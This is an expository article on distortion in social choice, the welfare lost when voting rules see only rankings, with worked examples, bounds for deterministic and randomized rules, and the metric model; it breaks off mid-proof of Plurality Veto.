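# Distortion in Social Choice and Learning from Human Feedback: How Much Welfare Is Lost by Aggregating Comparisons

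## What is distortion, and why do rankings lose welfare?

Social choice theory studies how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. In this field, distortion measures how much welfare a group can lose because its decision rule uses the order of people's preferences but not their strength. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the measure for voting in 2006, and others have since used it to study committees, public budgets and the matching of people to goods. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) applies it to the methods that train language models on people's comparisons between responses.

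Suppose that a town of 100 residents can build either a swimming pool or a library. On the ballots, 55 residents put the pool first and 45 the library, so the pool wins. Now give every resident one point of utility to divide between the projects, according to how much good each would do them. The 55 hardly mind which project goes ahead, and divide their point 0.52 to 0.48. The 45 have no use for a pool and put the whole point on the library. Average utility is then:

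Pool: 0.55 × 0.52 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.286

Library: 0.55 × 0.48 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.714

The town has passed up a project worth two and a half times as much as the one it chose.

Any deterministic voting rule can make this mistake, not just majority rule. In another town with the same ballots, the 55 pool voters care strongly (1 for the pool, 0 for the library) and the 45 library voters barely care (0.52 for the library, 0.48 for the pool). The pool's average value there is 0.766 and the library's is 0.234, so the majority chooses the better project. Because the ballots are identical, a deterministic rule picks the same project in both towns, which is the worse choice in one of them.

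Asking people for their utilities would solve the problem, but people mostly cannot supply them reliably, if at all. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues cite evidence from behavioural economics and psychology in *Optimal Social Choice Functions* that people struggle to assign utilities to options, while most find it much easier to compare and order them.

### The definition

There are n people and m alternatives. Person i has a utility function uᵢ, which assigns each alternative a nonnegative number. The welfare W(x) of an alternative x is the average of uᵢ(x) over all the people; many papers use the sum, which leaves every ratio unchanged. A ranking is consistent with uᵢ if it never places an alternative with lower utility above one with higher utility. A profile is the list of everyone's rankings. A deterministic rule maps each profile to one alternative. A randomized rule maps each profile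 to a lottery, which is a probability distribution over alternatives. The welfare of a lottery is the expected welfare of the alternative drawn.

The distortion of a rule f on a profile σ is

dist(f, σ) = sup { maxₓ W(x, u) / W(f(σ), u) : u consistent with σ }

where "sup", the supremum, is the smallest number that the ratio never exceeds. The distortion of the rule itself is the supremum of this quantity over all profiles. A value of 1 is perfect. A value of 4 means that the rule secures at least a quarter of the attainable welfare, whatever the utilities behind the votes.

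The formula describes a game against an adversary. People vote, the rule picks an outcome, and the adversary then chooses any utilities consistent with the ballots. In the town, if the rule picks the pool, the worst case is that the 55 are indifferent and the 45 value only the library. The library then has average welfare 0.725 and the pool 0.275, a ratio of 2.64. If the rule picks the library, the worst case is that the 45 are indifferent and the 55 value only the pool, which gives 0.775 against 0.225, a ratio of 3.44. The majority choice is therefore safer after all. In general, if a share p of the people prefer the winner, the worst ratio is (2 − p)/p, which is 3 for an even split. The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) begins with a two-option example that gives the same figure. Tossing a fair coin does better on an even split.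 Each person's two utilities add up to 1, so the coin always has expected welfare 0.5, while the better project can reach at most 0.75. The worst ratio is therefore 1.5, half that of any deterministic rule.

### Why utilities need a common scale

All of these figures assume that every resident has exactly one point. Without some such limit, the definition gives useless answers. If 99 people rank a above b, with utility 1 for a and 0 for b, and one person ranks b above a, with utility 1,000,000 for b, then b has about ten thousand times the welfare of a. The ballots don't rule this out. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2025) points out that no deterministic rule has bounded distortion without assumptions on utilities.

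Lotteries barely help. Boutilier and colleagues consider a profile in which each of the m alternatives is some voter's favourite. Any lottery must give some alternative a probability of 1/m or less, and an adversary can assign that alternative an enormous utility, which pushes the ratio up to about m. Drawing an alternative uniformly at random guarantees a ratio of at most m. Ge and colleagues note that, with many voters, this makes the uniform draw the best randomized rule, even though it ignores the ballots. A measure that ranks this rule first is not useful for judging voting rules.

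The usual remedy is the unit-sum convention, which makes each person's utilities add up to 1. A common alternative is the unit-range convention, which gives each person's favourite alternative utility 1 and their least preferred utility 0. The choice of convention can change the distortion. With only two alternatives, a resident whose utilities are 0.52 and 0.48 under unit-sum has utilities 1 and 0 under unit-range. All residents then have equally strong preferences, so majority rule has distortion 1. Whether the first town lost any welfare therefore depends on whether the convention lets residents be nearly indifferent between the only two projects on offer. With three or more alternatives, the middle ones can have any utility between 0 and 1 under unit-range, so rankings can lose welfare under either convention.

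Gölz and colleagues assume only that utilities lie between 0 and 1, which is weaker than both conventions. This assumption would not help with exact rankings, because dividing every utility in the 99-to-1 example by a million would bring them all into that range without changing the ratio. It is enough in their setting because people choose with some randomness, which depends on the size of the utility difference.

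The ratio is meaningful only if utilities have a fixed zero as well as a fixed scale. Adding 1 to every utility in the first town lowers the ratio from 2.5 to 1.33, although nobody's preferences have changed.

*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects arguments for giving everyone the same total utility. One is that equal totals are fair because they resemble one person, one vote, whereas with unequal totals the outcome follows whoever has the largest numbers. Another, which Aziz calls "self-serving", is that without normalization there is little hope of proving a reasonable guarantee. An old objection, associated with the economist Lionel Robbins, is that comparing one person's utility with another's has no sound basis. Boutilier and colleagues concede much of this, saying that a person's choices among gambles can reveal that person's utilities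 but give no satisfactory account of how to compare them with anyone else's.

Aziz avoids the objection with a different guarantee. If a rule has distortion D under normalized utilities, then no other available outcome gives every person at least D times the utility they get from the chosen one, and somebody strictly more. This guarantee compares each person only with themselves, so it holds however anyone's utilities are rescaled. But it is much weaker than the welfare guarantee, because a decision that is terrible for 99 people satisfies it if it suits the hundredth. Anyone who wants the welfare guarantee still has to accept the common scale.

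### Four voting rules on one example

Four rules recur in work on distortion, and a single profile of 100 people shows how they differ. Forty people rank the alternatives a, b, c (best first), 35 rank them b, c, a, and 25 rank them c, a, b.

Plurality elects the alternative that the most people rank first. Here a wins with 40 first places. The rule uses only the top choice on each ballot.

Borda gives an alternative two points for each first place and one for each second place (with m alternatives, m − 1 points for a first place, m − 2 for a second, and so on). The totals are 105 for a, 110 for b and 85 for c, so b wins. Equivalently, an alternative's Borda score is the average of its win rates against the others, where a win rate is the share of people who prefer it to another alternative. Alternative b has a win rate of 35% against a and 75% against c, so its Borda score is 55%.

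The Copeland rule compares every pair of alternatives by majority vote and elects the one that wins the most pairs. In the example, a beats b by 65 to 35, b beats c by 75 to 25, and c beats a by 60 to 40. Each alternative has one win, so Copeland needs a tie-break. This pattern is called a majority cycle, and it occurs here even though each person ranks the alternatives in a consistent order.

A maximal lottery handles cycles by randomizing among the alternatives. Suppose two players each name an alternative, and each player's payoff is the margin by which their choice beats the other's among the voters. A maximal lottery is an optimal mixed strategy in this game, so no other lottery beats it on average. In a cycle of three, each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives a 50%, b 20% and c 30%. Against a sure bet on a, the lottery draws b 20%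 of the time and loses by 30 points, draws c 30% of the time and wins by 20 points, and otherwise ties. The gains and losses cancel, as they also do against b and c.

To find the distortion of each outcome on this profile under the unit-sum convention, it is enough to check three utility patterns for each person: everything on the favourite, half on each of the top two, or a third on each alternative. Plurality chooses a. In the worst case for that choice, the 40 supporters of a spread their utility evenly, the 35 split theirs between b and c, and the 25 put all of theirs on c. Then a has welfare 0.133 and c has 0.558.

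| Rule | Outcome | Distortion on this profile |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | a | 4.19 |
| Borda | b | 5.50 |
| Copeland | three-way tie | 4.19 to 7.60, depending on the tie-break |
| Maximal lottery | a 50%, b 20%, c 30% | 2.16 |

The lottery does well for the same reason as the coin toss. It has some chance of drawing whichever alternative the adversary makes valuable. One profile is not enough to rank the rules in general.

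If 16 of the 25 people who rank c, a, b switch to c, b, a, the cycle disappears. Alternative b now beats a by 51 to 49 and still beats c, so it is a Condorcet winner, meaning an alternative that beats every other by majority. Copeland and the maximal lottery always choose a Condorcet winner when there is one. Plurality still elects a here, because nobody's first choice has changed. Borda chooses b in this example, but it can miss a Condorcet winner too. When 51 people rank a, b, c and 49 rank b, c, a, alternative a wins both of its contests by 51 to 49, but b beats it on Borda points by 149 to 102.

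### The origin of the measure and its rivals

The first researchers to use distortion were thinking of software. Caragiannis and Procaccia, in an early follow-up, describe teams of cooperating programs that could maximize welfare if every program reported its full utility function. When communication is limited, the programs vote instead, and distortion measures how much welfare is lost as a result. In 2012, Boutilier and colleagues applied distortion to people, who may not have numerical utilities to report. They also loosened the assumptions of Procaccia and Rosenschein, who had studied deterministic rules and kept distortion low by assuming that utilities follow the evenly spaced pattern of Borda points. Boutilier and colleagues allowed lotteries and required only that utilities sum to 1. The line of work that followed is called implicit utilitarian voting, because it aims to maximize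 total utility but the utilities are only implicit in the rankings.

For most of its history, voting theory judged rules by other standards. *Computational Voting Theory* (Procaccia, 2008) traces its mathematics from Condorcet and Borda through Lewis Carroll to the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow wrote down properties, or axioms, that a fair procedure should have, and asked which procedures have them. His theorem states that with three or more alternatives, no method of turning individual rankings into a collective ranking can respect unanimity, order each pair without regard to the other alternatives, and avoid making one person a dictator. The axiomatic approach needs no utilities, which makes it attractive to anyone who shares Robbins's doubts. But it does not distinguish degrees of failure, so a rule that violates an axiom once in a million elections counts the same as one that violates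 it often.

The two approaches can lead to very different conclusions. When people rank exactly according to their utilities, plurality has the best distortion that any deterministic rule can achieve, up to a constant factor, while Copeland and Borda have unbounded distortion. Yet plurality is vulnerable to spoilers, minor candidates who cannot win but change the winner by drawing votes from a similar rival. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) think that such results have limited the influence of distortion on the design of real voting systems, and they blame the assumption that people rank without error.

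A third measure is average performance, the welfare a rule obtains on average over electorates drawn from a model of voters, found by simulation or by calculation. Boutilier and colleagues show that if every utility is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, Borda maximizes expected welfare. This is because the expected utility of the alternative in position k of a ranking is (m + 1 − k)/(m + 1), which falls in equal steps, as Borda points do. For three alternatives, the values are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. In the cycle example, this gives b an expected welfare of 0.525 and a 0.5125. So b is about 2% better on average, although a has the lower distortion, where the worst-case factors were four and five.

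How much welfare rankings lose on average depends on the model of voters. *Optimal Social Choice Functions* reports that Borda and several other scoring rules had very low expected distortion in tests on a random utility model and on real data. But *Beyond the worst case* (2023), which also draws people's values independently from a common distribution, reports that all voting rules have high distortion on average under a definition adapted to that setting. Rank is a fair guide to value when values spread evenly over a range, but a poor one when a few people value an alternative at 1 and nearly everyone else values it at 0. Worst-case distortion doesn't require choosing a model, but the worst case may be rare.

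### Where the loss comes from

The most obvious reason rankings lose welfare is that they don't record how strongly a voter prefers one option to another. In *Voting with Intensive Preferences*, Kahng, Latifian and Shah imagine a vegetarian student who ranks four restaurants b, d, c, a for a group lunch. She would be happy at b or d but could eat little at c or a. Borda gives the restaurants 3, 2, 1 and 0 points in the order she ranked them, which treats the gaps between them as equal, and her ranking alone gives no reason to do otherwise.

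Real choices also contain noise. Someone comparing two options of nearly equal value may pick the worse one, or pick differently next week. Noise can mislead a rule, but people pick the worse option more often when the two are close in value, so the frequency of these reversals gives some information about how strongly they prefer one to the other.

Differences in utility are harder to recover from comparisons when people disagree. Gölz and colleagues observe that if enough noisy comparisons all reflect the same utilities, a statistician could recover the differences in utility and choose the best alternative every time. A mixed population has no common set of utilities. Suppose that a fifth of the people care a great deal about y and always choose it over x, while the other four fifths prefer x so slightly that they choose it only 62.5% of the time. The welfare of y is higher, yet x wins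 exactly half of all comparisons, just as it would if nobody cared either way.

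## How much welfare must be lost when a rule sees exact rankings?

Suppose everyone ranks all m alternatives in exact order of utility. How much welfare a rule can lose then depends on m and on whether the rule may randomize. Utilities follow the unit-sum convention until the last part of this section.

### Rules that name a single winner

With n people and m alternatives, the plurality winner has at least n/m first places, because that is the average. Each person's utilities add up to 1, so everyone who ranks the winner first gives it utility of at least 1/m. The winner's average utility is therefore at least 1/m × 1/m = 1/m². No alternative has average utility above 1, so plurality's distortion is at most m².

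Other deterministic rules can't do much better. In an early example that Boutilier and colleagues credit to Procaccia and Rosenschein, two of the m alternatives each get half of the first places. The ratio, which was 3 for an even split between two projects, is then m + 1. To raise it to the order of m², the adversary needs a compromise alternative that nobody ranks first but many people may value highly.

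Divide the people into m − 1 equal blocks, each with its own favourite, and let everyone rank the one remaining alternative second. With four alternatives and 90 people, the ballots could be:

| People | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 30 | a, d, b, c |
| 30 | b, d, c, a |
| 30 | c, d, a, b |

If the rule picks d, the adversary lets everyone put the whole point on their favourite. Then d has no welfare at all and the ratio is infinite. If the rule picks one of the favourites, say a, the adversary makes a's 30 supporters indifferent, at 0.25 for each alternative, and lets the other 60 split their point equally between their favourite and d. Average utility is then:

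a: 30 × 0.25 / 90 = 0.083

d: (30 × 0.25 + 60 × 0.5) / 90 = 0.417

With four alternatives, the ratio is 5. With m alternatives, the same utilities give a ratio of 1 + m(m − 2)/2, which is 41 for ten alternatives and 4,901 for a hundred. Every deterministic rule must pick either the compromise or a favourite, so none can avoid a loss of order m². Caragiannis and Procaccia (2011) and *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting* (Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) established that m² is the right order.

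The 90 ballots also show why Borda has infinite distortion. Alternative d gets two points from everyone, 180 in all, while a, b and c get 120 each. Borda therefore elects d, which may be worthless to everybody. Copeland and the maximal lottery also choose d, because it beats each rival by 60 to 30 and is therefore the Condorcet winner. The maximal lottery is allowed to randomize, but that doesn't help here because it gives d probability 1.

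Caragiannis and colleagues give an exact formula for the distortion of any winner w on any set of ballots. For a rival x, the worst ratio is

1 + m × (sum of 1/rankᵢ(x) over everyone who prefers x to w) / (number of people who rank w first)

and the distortion is the largest value over all rivals. The formula follows from treating each person separately. Someone who ranks w first must give it at least 1/m, and the adversary makes that person indifferent. Someone who prefers x to w can give w nothing and x as much as 1/k, where k is the position of x on the ballot. The rest put everything on a favourite that is neither w nor x. If a wins on the 90 ballots, the formula gives 5 against b, 5 against d and 6.33 against c, which picks up some value from the people who rank it third.

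Only first places appear in the denominator, so a winner needs them to keep distortion low. For a plurality winner, the sum in the numerator is at most n/2, because no rival has more first places than the winner and each voter who ranks the rival below first adds at most one half. Plurality's distortion is therefore exactly 1 + m²/2. With ten alternatives this is 51, while no deterministic rule can get below 41.

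All of this assumes that people vote for their favourite. Caragiannis and Procaccia studied voters that were programs, so they could also change how the votes were cast. In Boutilier and colleagues' description, a program can vote for each alternative with probability proportional to the program's utility for it. An alternative's expected share of the vote then equals its welfare, and with enough voters plurality selects the best one.

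### Why a lottery helps

Under unit-sum, the uniform draw gives each person an expected utility of exactly 1/m, so its ratio is at most m. This is already a better guarantee than any deterministic rule has.

A lottery can do better still by using the ballots. The alternatives' welfare adds up to 1, so at most √m of them can have welfare of 1/√m or more. If a rule could identify these alternatives, it could choose each with probability 1/√m and get at least 1/√m of the best one's welfare. If there were none, the uniform draw would be within a factor of √m. Rankings narrow down which alternatives these are, but don't identify them exactly.

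The harmonic rule of Boutilier and colleagues uses a scoring system in which each person gives 1 point to their first choice, 1/2 to their second, 1/3 to their third and so on. These points are upper limits on utility. A person who ranks an alternative in position k values at least k − 1 others as much or more, so its utility to them is at most 1/k. If s(x) is the average number of points that x receives, then W(x) ≤ s(x). The scores of all the alternatives add up to H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is roughly the natural logarithm of m. With probability 1/2 the rule draws an alternative uniformly at random, and otherwise it draws one with probability proportional to its score.

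To bound the distortion, let x be the best alternative and compare its score with the threshold √(H/m).

If s(x) is at or above the threshold, the rule draws x with probability at least s(x)/(2H), which is at least 1/(2√(mH)). The lottery's expected welfare is therefore at least W(x)/(2√(mH)).

If s(x) is below the threshold, so is W(x). The uniform half of the lottery alone contributes 1/(2m) to expected welfare, so the ratio is below 2m√(H/m) = 2√(mH).

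Both cases give the same bound, 2√(mH), which is of order √(m log m). For a hundred alternatives the bound is 45.6, compared with at least 4,901 for any deterministic rule.

No lottery can reduce distortion below the order of √m. To show this, Boutilier and colleagues divide the people into √m equal groups, each with its own favourite. Any lottery must give at least one of these favourites a probability of 1/√m or less. The adversary assigns all of that group's utility to its favourite and makes everyone else indifferent. The favourite then has welfare of at least 1/√m. The lottery's expected welfare includes at most 1/m from the group and less than 1/m from everyone else, so the ratio is above √m/2.

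This left a gap between √m and √(m log m). Boutilier and colleagues nearly closed it with a more intricate rule, whose bound exceeds √m only by a factor of order log* m. Here log* m is the number of times you must take the logarithm of m before the result is at most 1, which is in single digits for any practical m. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) removed the extra factor using an idea from committee elections.

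A committee of k alternatives is stable if, for every challenger outside it, fewer than n/k of the n people prefer the challenger to all of its members. Some profiles have no stable committee, but there is always a stable lottery over committees, meaning that the expected number of such people is below n/k for every challenger. To see why, suppose an opponent draws the challenger from some probability distribution and we draw the k members independently from the same one. The challenger is one of k + 1 interchangeable draws, so the chance that a given person strictly prefers it to all the others is at most 1/(k + 1), which is less than 1/k. The minimax theorem for two-player games then implies that a single lottery works against every challenger.

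The stable lottery rule uses committees of size √m. With probability 1/2, it draws a committee from the stable lottery and picks one of its members at random. Otherwise, it picks uniformly from all the alternatives. Let W₁ and W₂ be the expected welfare in the first and second cases, and let x be the best alternative.

- Everyone who doesn't prefer x to the whole committee finds a member at least as good as x. The members' combined welfare is therefore at least W(x) minus the share of people who do prefer x, which averages less than 1/√m. Since the rule picks each of the √m members with equal probability, √m × W₁ ≥ W(x) − 1/√m.
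- The uniform draw has W₂ = 1/m, so √m × W₂ = 1/√m.

Adding the two lines gives √m × (W₁ + W₂) ≥ W(x). The rule's welfare is the average of W₁ and W₂, so its distortion is at most 2√m. For a hundred alternatives, this upper bound is 20 and the lower bound is 5.

The proof connects welfare with representation. A lottery that neglects the favourites of a large group risks losing welfare, because that group may be the one that cares about the outcome. The guarantee holds only in expectation, so a town that builds one pool or one library, and therefore draws only once, may still get a poor result. Caragiannis and colleagues consider randomized rules most practical when the draw is repeated or the voters are indifferent to the risk, as software may be. If the alternatives can share a budget, the probabilities can also serve as budget shares, and no draw is needed.

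### The best lottery for the votes at hand

The harmonic and stable lottery rules limit worst-case distortion over all possible ballots, but they may do worse than necessary on the ballots people actually cast. An instance-optimal rule selects the lottery with the lowest distortion on those ballots. For the 90 ballots above, that lottery gives d a probability of 5/23 and each of the others 6/23. Its distortion is 23/11, or about 2.09, compared with 6.33 for the best single winner. The uniform draw has a distortion of 2.11, so using the ballots to set the probabilities helps little here.

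The optimal lottery reduces distortion more when people agree. Ebadian and colleagues give an example with three ballots, which rank the options a b c, b a c and a c b. A lottery that picks a, b and c with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% has distortion 1.91. The optimal lottery picks a with probability 58.8% and b with probability 41.2%, never picks c, and has distortion 1.54.

Finding such a lottery means satisfying a condition for infinitely many possible sets of utilities at once. A lottery p has distortion at most D if W(x) − D × W(p) is never positive, for any alternative x and any utilities consistent with the ballots. The condition is also not linear, because W(p) multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown utilities. Boutilier and colleagues showed that the problem can still be solved with a linear program, which optimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. Standard software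 solves linear programs efficiently, and in this one the numbers of variables and constraints are proportional to nm².

*Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the worst case always occurs at dichotomous utilities, where a person values their top r alternatives at 1/r each and the rest at 0. The proof uses the fact that every unit-sum utility function is a weighted average of these patterns. For example, utilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are 20% of (1, 0, 0), 20% of (½, ½, 0) and 60% of (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). For a fixed x and D, each person contributes a separate linear term to W(x) − D × W(p). A linear function of a weighted average can't exceed its value at the best of the components, so the adversary can always do at least as well by choosing a single pattern for each person. This is why three patterns per person were enough for the four voting rules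 compared earlier on three alternatives.

With only m patterns to check for each person, the problem becomes manageable. Let qₓ be D times the probability of x. The program is then:

Minimize the sum of all qₓ, with no qₓ negative, so that for every alternative x

Σᵢ maxᵣ (1/r) × (1 if x is in i's top r, otherwise 0, minus the total q of i's top r) ≤ 0

The minimum is the distortion, and dividing each qₓ by it gives the probabilities. For the 90 ballots, q is 5/11 for d and 6/11 for each of the others, which adds up to 23/11. Many of the maxima overlap, and the paper shares them to reduce the size of the linear program to the order of nm. This cut the median running time from 51.6 seconds to 0.84 seconds on 7,742 real profiles from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. The paper also gives a faster way to compute the distortion of another rule's lottery without a linear program.

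The instance-optimal rule is at least as good as the stable lottery rule on every profile, so its distortion is also at most 2√m. Boutilier and colleagues had left open whether its distortion was of order √m.

Dichotomous utilities also make it possible to compute the exact distortion of some rules over all profiles, at least with few alternatives. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* does this for randomized scoring rules, which choose each alternative with probability proportional to its points. With m alternatives, the computation needs to consider only 2ᵐ − 2 types of voter, or 30 for five alternatives. The optimization is still hard, and the paper reports results only up to five alternatives. In the table, the plurality row comes from the formula 1 + m²/2, and the other figures come from Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues.

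| Rule | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 13.5 |
| Best deterministic scoring rule found | 3 | 5.5 | 8.33 | 11.42 |
| Favourite of a randomly drawn person | 1.52 | 2.16 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Lottery by Borda points | 1.52 | 2.00 | 2.56 | 3.15 |
| Lottery by harmonic points alone | 1.56 | 1.99 | 2.35 | 2.68 |
| Best randomized scoring rule | 1.50 | 1.87 | 2.19 | 2.47 |
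| Lower bound for any rule | 1.50 | 1.84 | 2.09 | 2.30 |

Borda points work poorly for choosing a single winner but well for weighting a lottery. The deterministic Borda rule can choose an alternative that nobody values, whereas a lottery weighted by Borda points also gives substantial probability to people's favourites. The general bounds can be loose when there are few alternatives. With five, the proof for the harmonic rule guarantees only that distortion is at most 6.8, while a lottery weighted by harmonic points alone never does worse than 2.68.

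### Does the theory recommend plurality?

Few voting theorists would choose plurality, so one could take its advantage over Borda and Copeland as a reason to distrust the measure.

That advantage depends on extreme preferences. On the 90 ballots, d has zero welfare only if all 90 people get nothing from their second choice. If everyone's utilities for their first through fourth choices are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, then d has welfare 0.3 and the others have 0.233 each, so Borda and Copeland pick the best alternative and plurality doesn't.

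It also depends on measuring loss as a ratio, which becomes infinite when the winner's welfare is zero. Caragiannis and colleagues also study regret, the largest possible difference in average utility between the best alternative and the winner. If d wins on the 90 ballots, the regret is 0.333, because only 30 people prefer any given rival to d. If a wins, the regret is 0.444, because c may be worth a full point to 30 people and a third of a point to another 30. The Condorcet winner, d, is therefore the safer choice by this measure. Over all profiles, plurality still has the lowest possible worst-case regret, 0.5. But a rule that minimizes regret on each set of ballots need not choose the alternative with the most first places. In experiments on synthetic and real data, they found that such a rule did better on average than all the others they tried, even when they scored the rules by distortion.

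Plurality is also not quite the best rule for minimizing worst-case distortion. With four alternatives, its distortion is 9, while the best scoring rule found in the 2026 search has a distortion of 8.33. That rule gives 0.65, 0.26, 0.09 and 0 points for first through fourth place, so counting lower positions on the ballot helps somewhat even in the worst case. The search used a fine grid, so a slightly better rule may exist.

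These replies weaken the case for plurality, but the m² theorem still holds. The stronger reply is to question the assumption of exact rankings. Alipour and Goyal show that Borda and Copeland have better guarantees than plurality when choices are noisy.

### Other ways of scaling utilities

Under the unit-range convention, each voter values their favourite at 1, however many other alternatives they like. A plurality winner with 1/m of the first places therefore has welfare of at least 1/m, instead of 1/m², and its distortion is at most m. The block profile again shows that no deterministic rule can do much better. If a wins on the 90 ballots, only its 30 supporters need value it, and everyone may value d at 1, which gives a ratio of 3. In general the ratio is m − 1. If d wins, everyone may value it at 0, so Borda and Copeland still have infinite distortion. The unit-range convention reduces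 the loss but doesn't answer the objection about plurality.

These examples use only the values 0 and 1, so they also apply to approval utilities, where a person either likes an alternative or doesn't. Someone with such utilities may still find it easier to submit a ranking. Ebadian and colleagues give the example of a project leader who prefers larger budgets to smaller ones but doesn't yet know how much money the project needs.

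For lotteries, the best bound has the same order under all three conventions. The proof for the stable lottery rule assumes only that no utility exceeds 1 and that each person's utilities total at least 1, which is true under all three. The harmonic rule does worse outside unit-sum, because the points a person gives an alternative are no longer an upper bound on their utility for it. For example, a person may value ten alternatives at 1 each, but the tenth still gets only a tenth of a point.

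| Utilities | Best deterministic rule | Best randomized rule | Harmonic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-sum | order m² | order √m | order √(m log m) |
| Unit-range or approval | order m | order √m | order m^(2/3) (log m)^(1/3) |
| No common scale | unbounded | order m | order m |

The harmonic rule partly makes up for this by being strategyproof, meaning that nobody can raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking. No strategyproof rule has distortion of a lower order than √(m log m) under unit-sum, or than m^(2/3) under unit-range. Requiring strategyproofness therefore accounts for the logarithmic gap under unit-sum, and it increases distortion by more under unit-range.

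All the bounds in the table grow with m. The growth can stop if we make stronger assumptions, such as that preferences follow distances, or if we have better information, such as when people also answer a few questions about how much they care.

Measuring welfare by the geometric mean of people's utilities, called Nash welfare, instead of the ordinary average removes the need for a common scale. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies the Nash welfare of every outcome by the same factor, so the ratios between outcomes don't change. Ebadian and colleagues prove that some lottery always has distortion of at most 2(1 + ln 2m) for Nash welfare, whatever the utilities behind the rankings. For a hundred alternatives, that bound is 12.6. The geometric mean is zero whenever one person gets nothing, so a good lottery has to give everyone some chance of an outcome they value. Someone who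 doubts that utilities can be compared between people can accept this guarantee, but maximizing Nash welfare is a different goal from maximizing average utility.

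## How far does the loss shrink when preferences follow distances?

The unit-sum convention gives people a common scale by assumption. The metric model, which Elliot Anshelevich, Onkar Bhardwaj and John Postl introduced in 2015, uses distance as the common scale. People and alternatives are points in some space, such as a political spectrum, a map of possible library sites, or a set of tastes with many dimensions. The cost of alternative x to person i is the distance d(i, x) between them. Everyone ranks the alternatives from nearest to farthest, and the rule takes only these rankings as input.

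Average cost C(x) replaces welfare, so lower is better. Metric distortion is the worst-case ratio of the cost of the rule's choice to the lowest available cost, over all spaces consistent with the rankings. Distances must satisfy the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route.

This limits how strong hidden preferences can be. Suppose that a share p of the people prefer w to x.

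- Anyone who prefers w is at least as far from x as from w, and the two distances add up to at least d(w, x). That person is therefore at least d(w, x)/2 from x, so C(x) ≥ p × d(w, x)/2.
- Anyone who prefers x is at most d(w, x) farther from w than from x, and the others are no farther from w at all. So C(w) ≤ C(x) + (1 − p) × d(w, x).

Together these give C(w)/C(x) ≤ 2/p − 1. A Condorcet winner has p > 1/2 against every rival, so its distortion is below 3 for any number of alternatives. On the previous section's 90 ballots, alternative d beats each rival by 60 to 30, so its metric distortion is at most 2, although its distortion under unit-sum was infinite.

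### Two people, two alternatives

*Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) uses an example with two people and two options to show why no deterministic rule can guarantee distortion below 3. Person 1 prefers a to b, person 2 prefers b to a, and the two options are one unit apart.

If person 1 is at a and person 2 is halfway between the alternatives, the average distance is 1/4 to a and 3/4 to b. If person 1 is halfway and person 2 is at b, these distances are swapped. The ballots are the same in both cases, so any deterministic rule picks the same alternative in both, and in one case that alternative is three times as far away on average as the other.

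A lottery that picks a with probability q has a ratio of 3 − 2q in the first case and 1 + 2q in the second. The larger of these is smallest at q = 1/2, where both equal 2, so no lottery can guarantee a ratio below 2.

For an even split under unit-sum, the coin had a distortion of 1.5. The distortion differs here only because it compares distances instead of utilities. If each person's utility is 1 minus their distance, the two cases above are exactly the unit-sum worst cases. The coin's expected utility is 0.5 and the best option's is 0.75, a ratio of 1.5. Its expected distance is 0.5 and the best option's is 0.25, a ratio of 2.

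### How deterministic rules reached 3

When a majority cycle leaves no Condorcet winner, a rule can only choose a candidate that meets a weaker condition, such as a Copeland winner, which has the most pairwise wins. A Copeland winner w either beats a given rival x or beats some y that beats x. Otherwise x would beat w and everything that w beats, and would have more wins. *Stay or Switch?* (Fujii, Oh and Sakaue, 2026) derives from earlier work by David Kempe that a chain of k majority wins from one candidate to another limits their cost ratio to 2k + 1. A Copeland winner is connected to every rival by a chain of at most two wins, so its distortion is at most 5.

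Plurality does much worse, so the metric model reverses the earlier ranking of the two rules. Plurality's winner may have only 1/m of the first places, and the formula 2/p − 1 then gives a ratio of 2m − 1, or 19 with ten alternatives. The adversary can reach this ratio by placing all the other alternatives at a single point, where they split the votes of the people there, and putting the winner's supporters halfway between that point and the winner. This is the spoiler problem, which unit-sum distortion hardly penalized.

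Anshelevich and his co-authors conjectured that some deterministic rule achieves a distortion of 3. In 2019, Kamesh Munagala and Kangning Wang achieved 2 + √5, or about 4.236, with a rule that uses the sizes of majorities. Against each rival, their winner needs either a win rate of at least 38.2% or strong enough support through an intermediate alternative. A 38.2% win rate is enough because it limits the distortion to 2/0.382 − 1 ≈ 4.236. Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah proved the conjecture in 2020. Two years later, Fatih Kizilkaya and David Kempe found Plurality Veto, a much simpler rule with the same guarantee.

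Each alternative starts with one point for every first place. People then take turns to veto, and each removes a point from their least preferred alternative among those that still have points. There are as many vetoes as points, and the alternative that loses the last point wins. On the cycle profile from the first section, the scores are:

| Stage | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First places | 40 | 35 | 25 |
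| After the 40 who rank a, b, c | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| After the 35 who rank b, c, a | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| After the 25 who rank c, a, b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first group removes all 25 of c's points and then 15 of b's. The last group removes b's remaining 20 and then a's remaining 5, so a wins.

The proof that this rule has distortion 3 takes a few lines. Let w be the winner, x any other alternative, and v(i) the alternative that person i vetoes. Since w still had points when i cast the veto, i ranks w at least as high as v(i). Therefore

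d(i, w) ≤ d(i, v(i)) ≤ d(i, x) + d(x, v(i))

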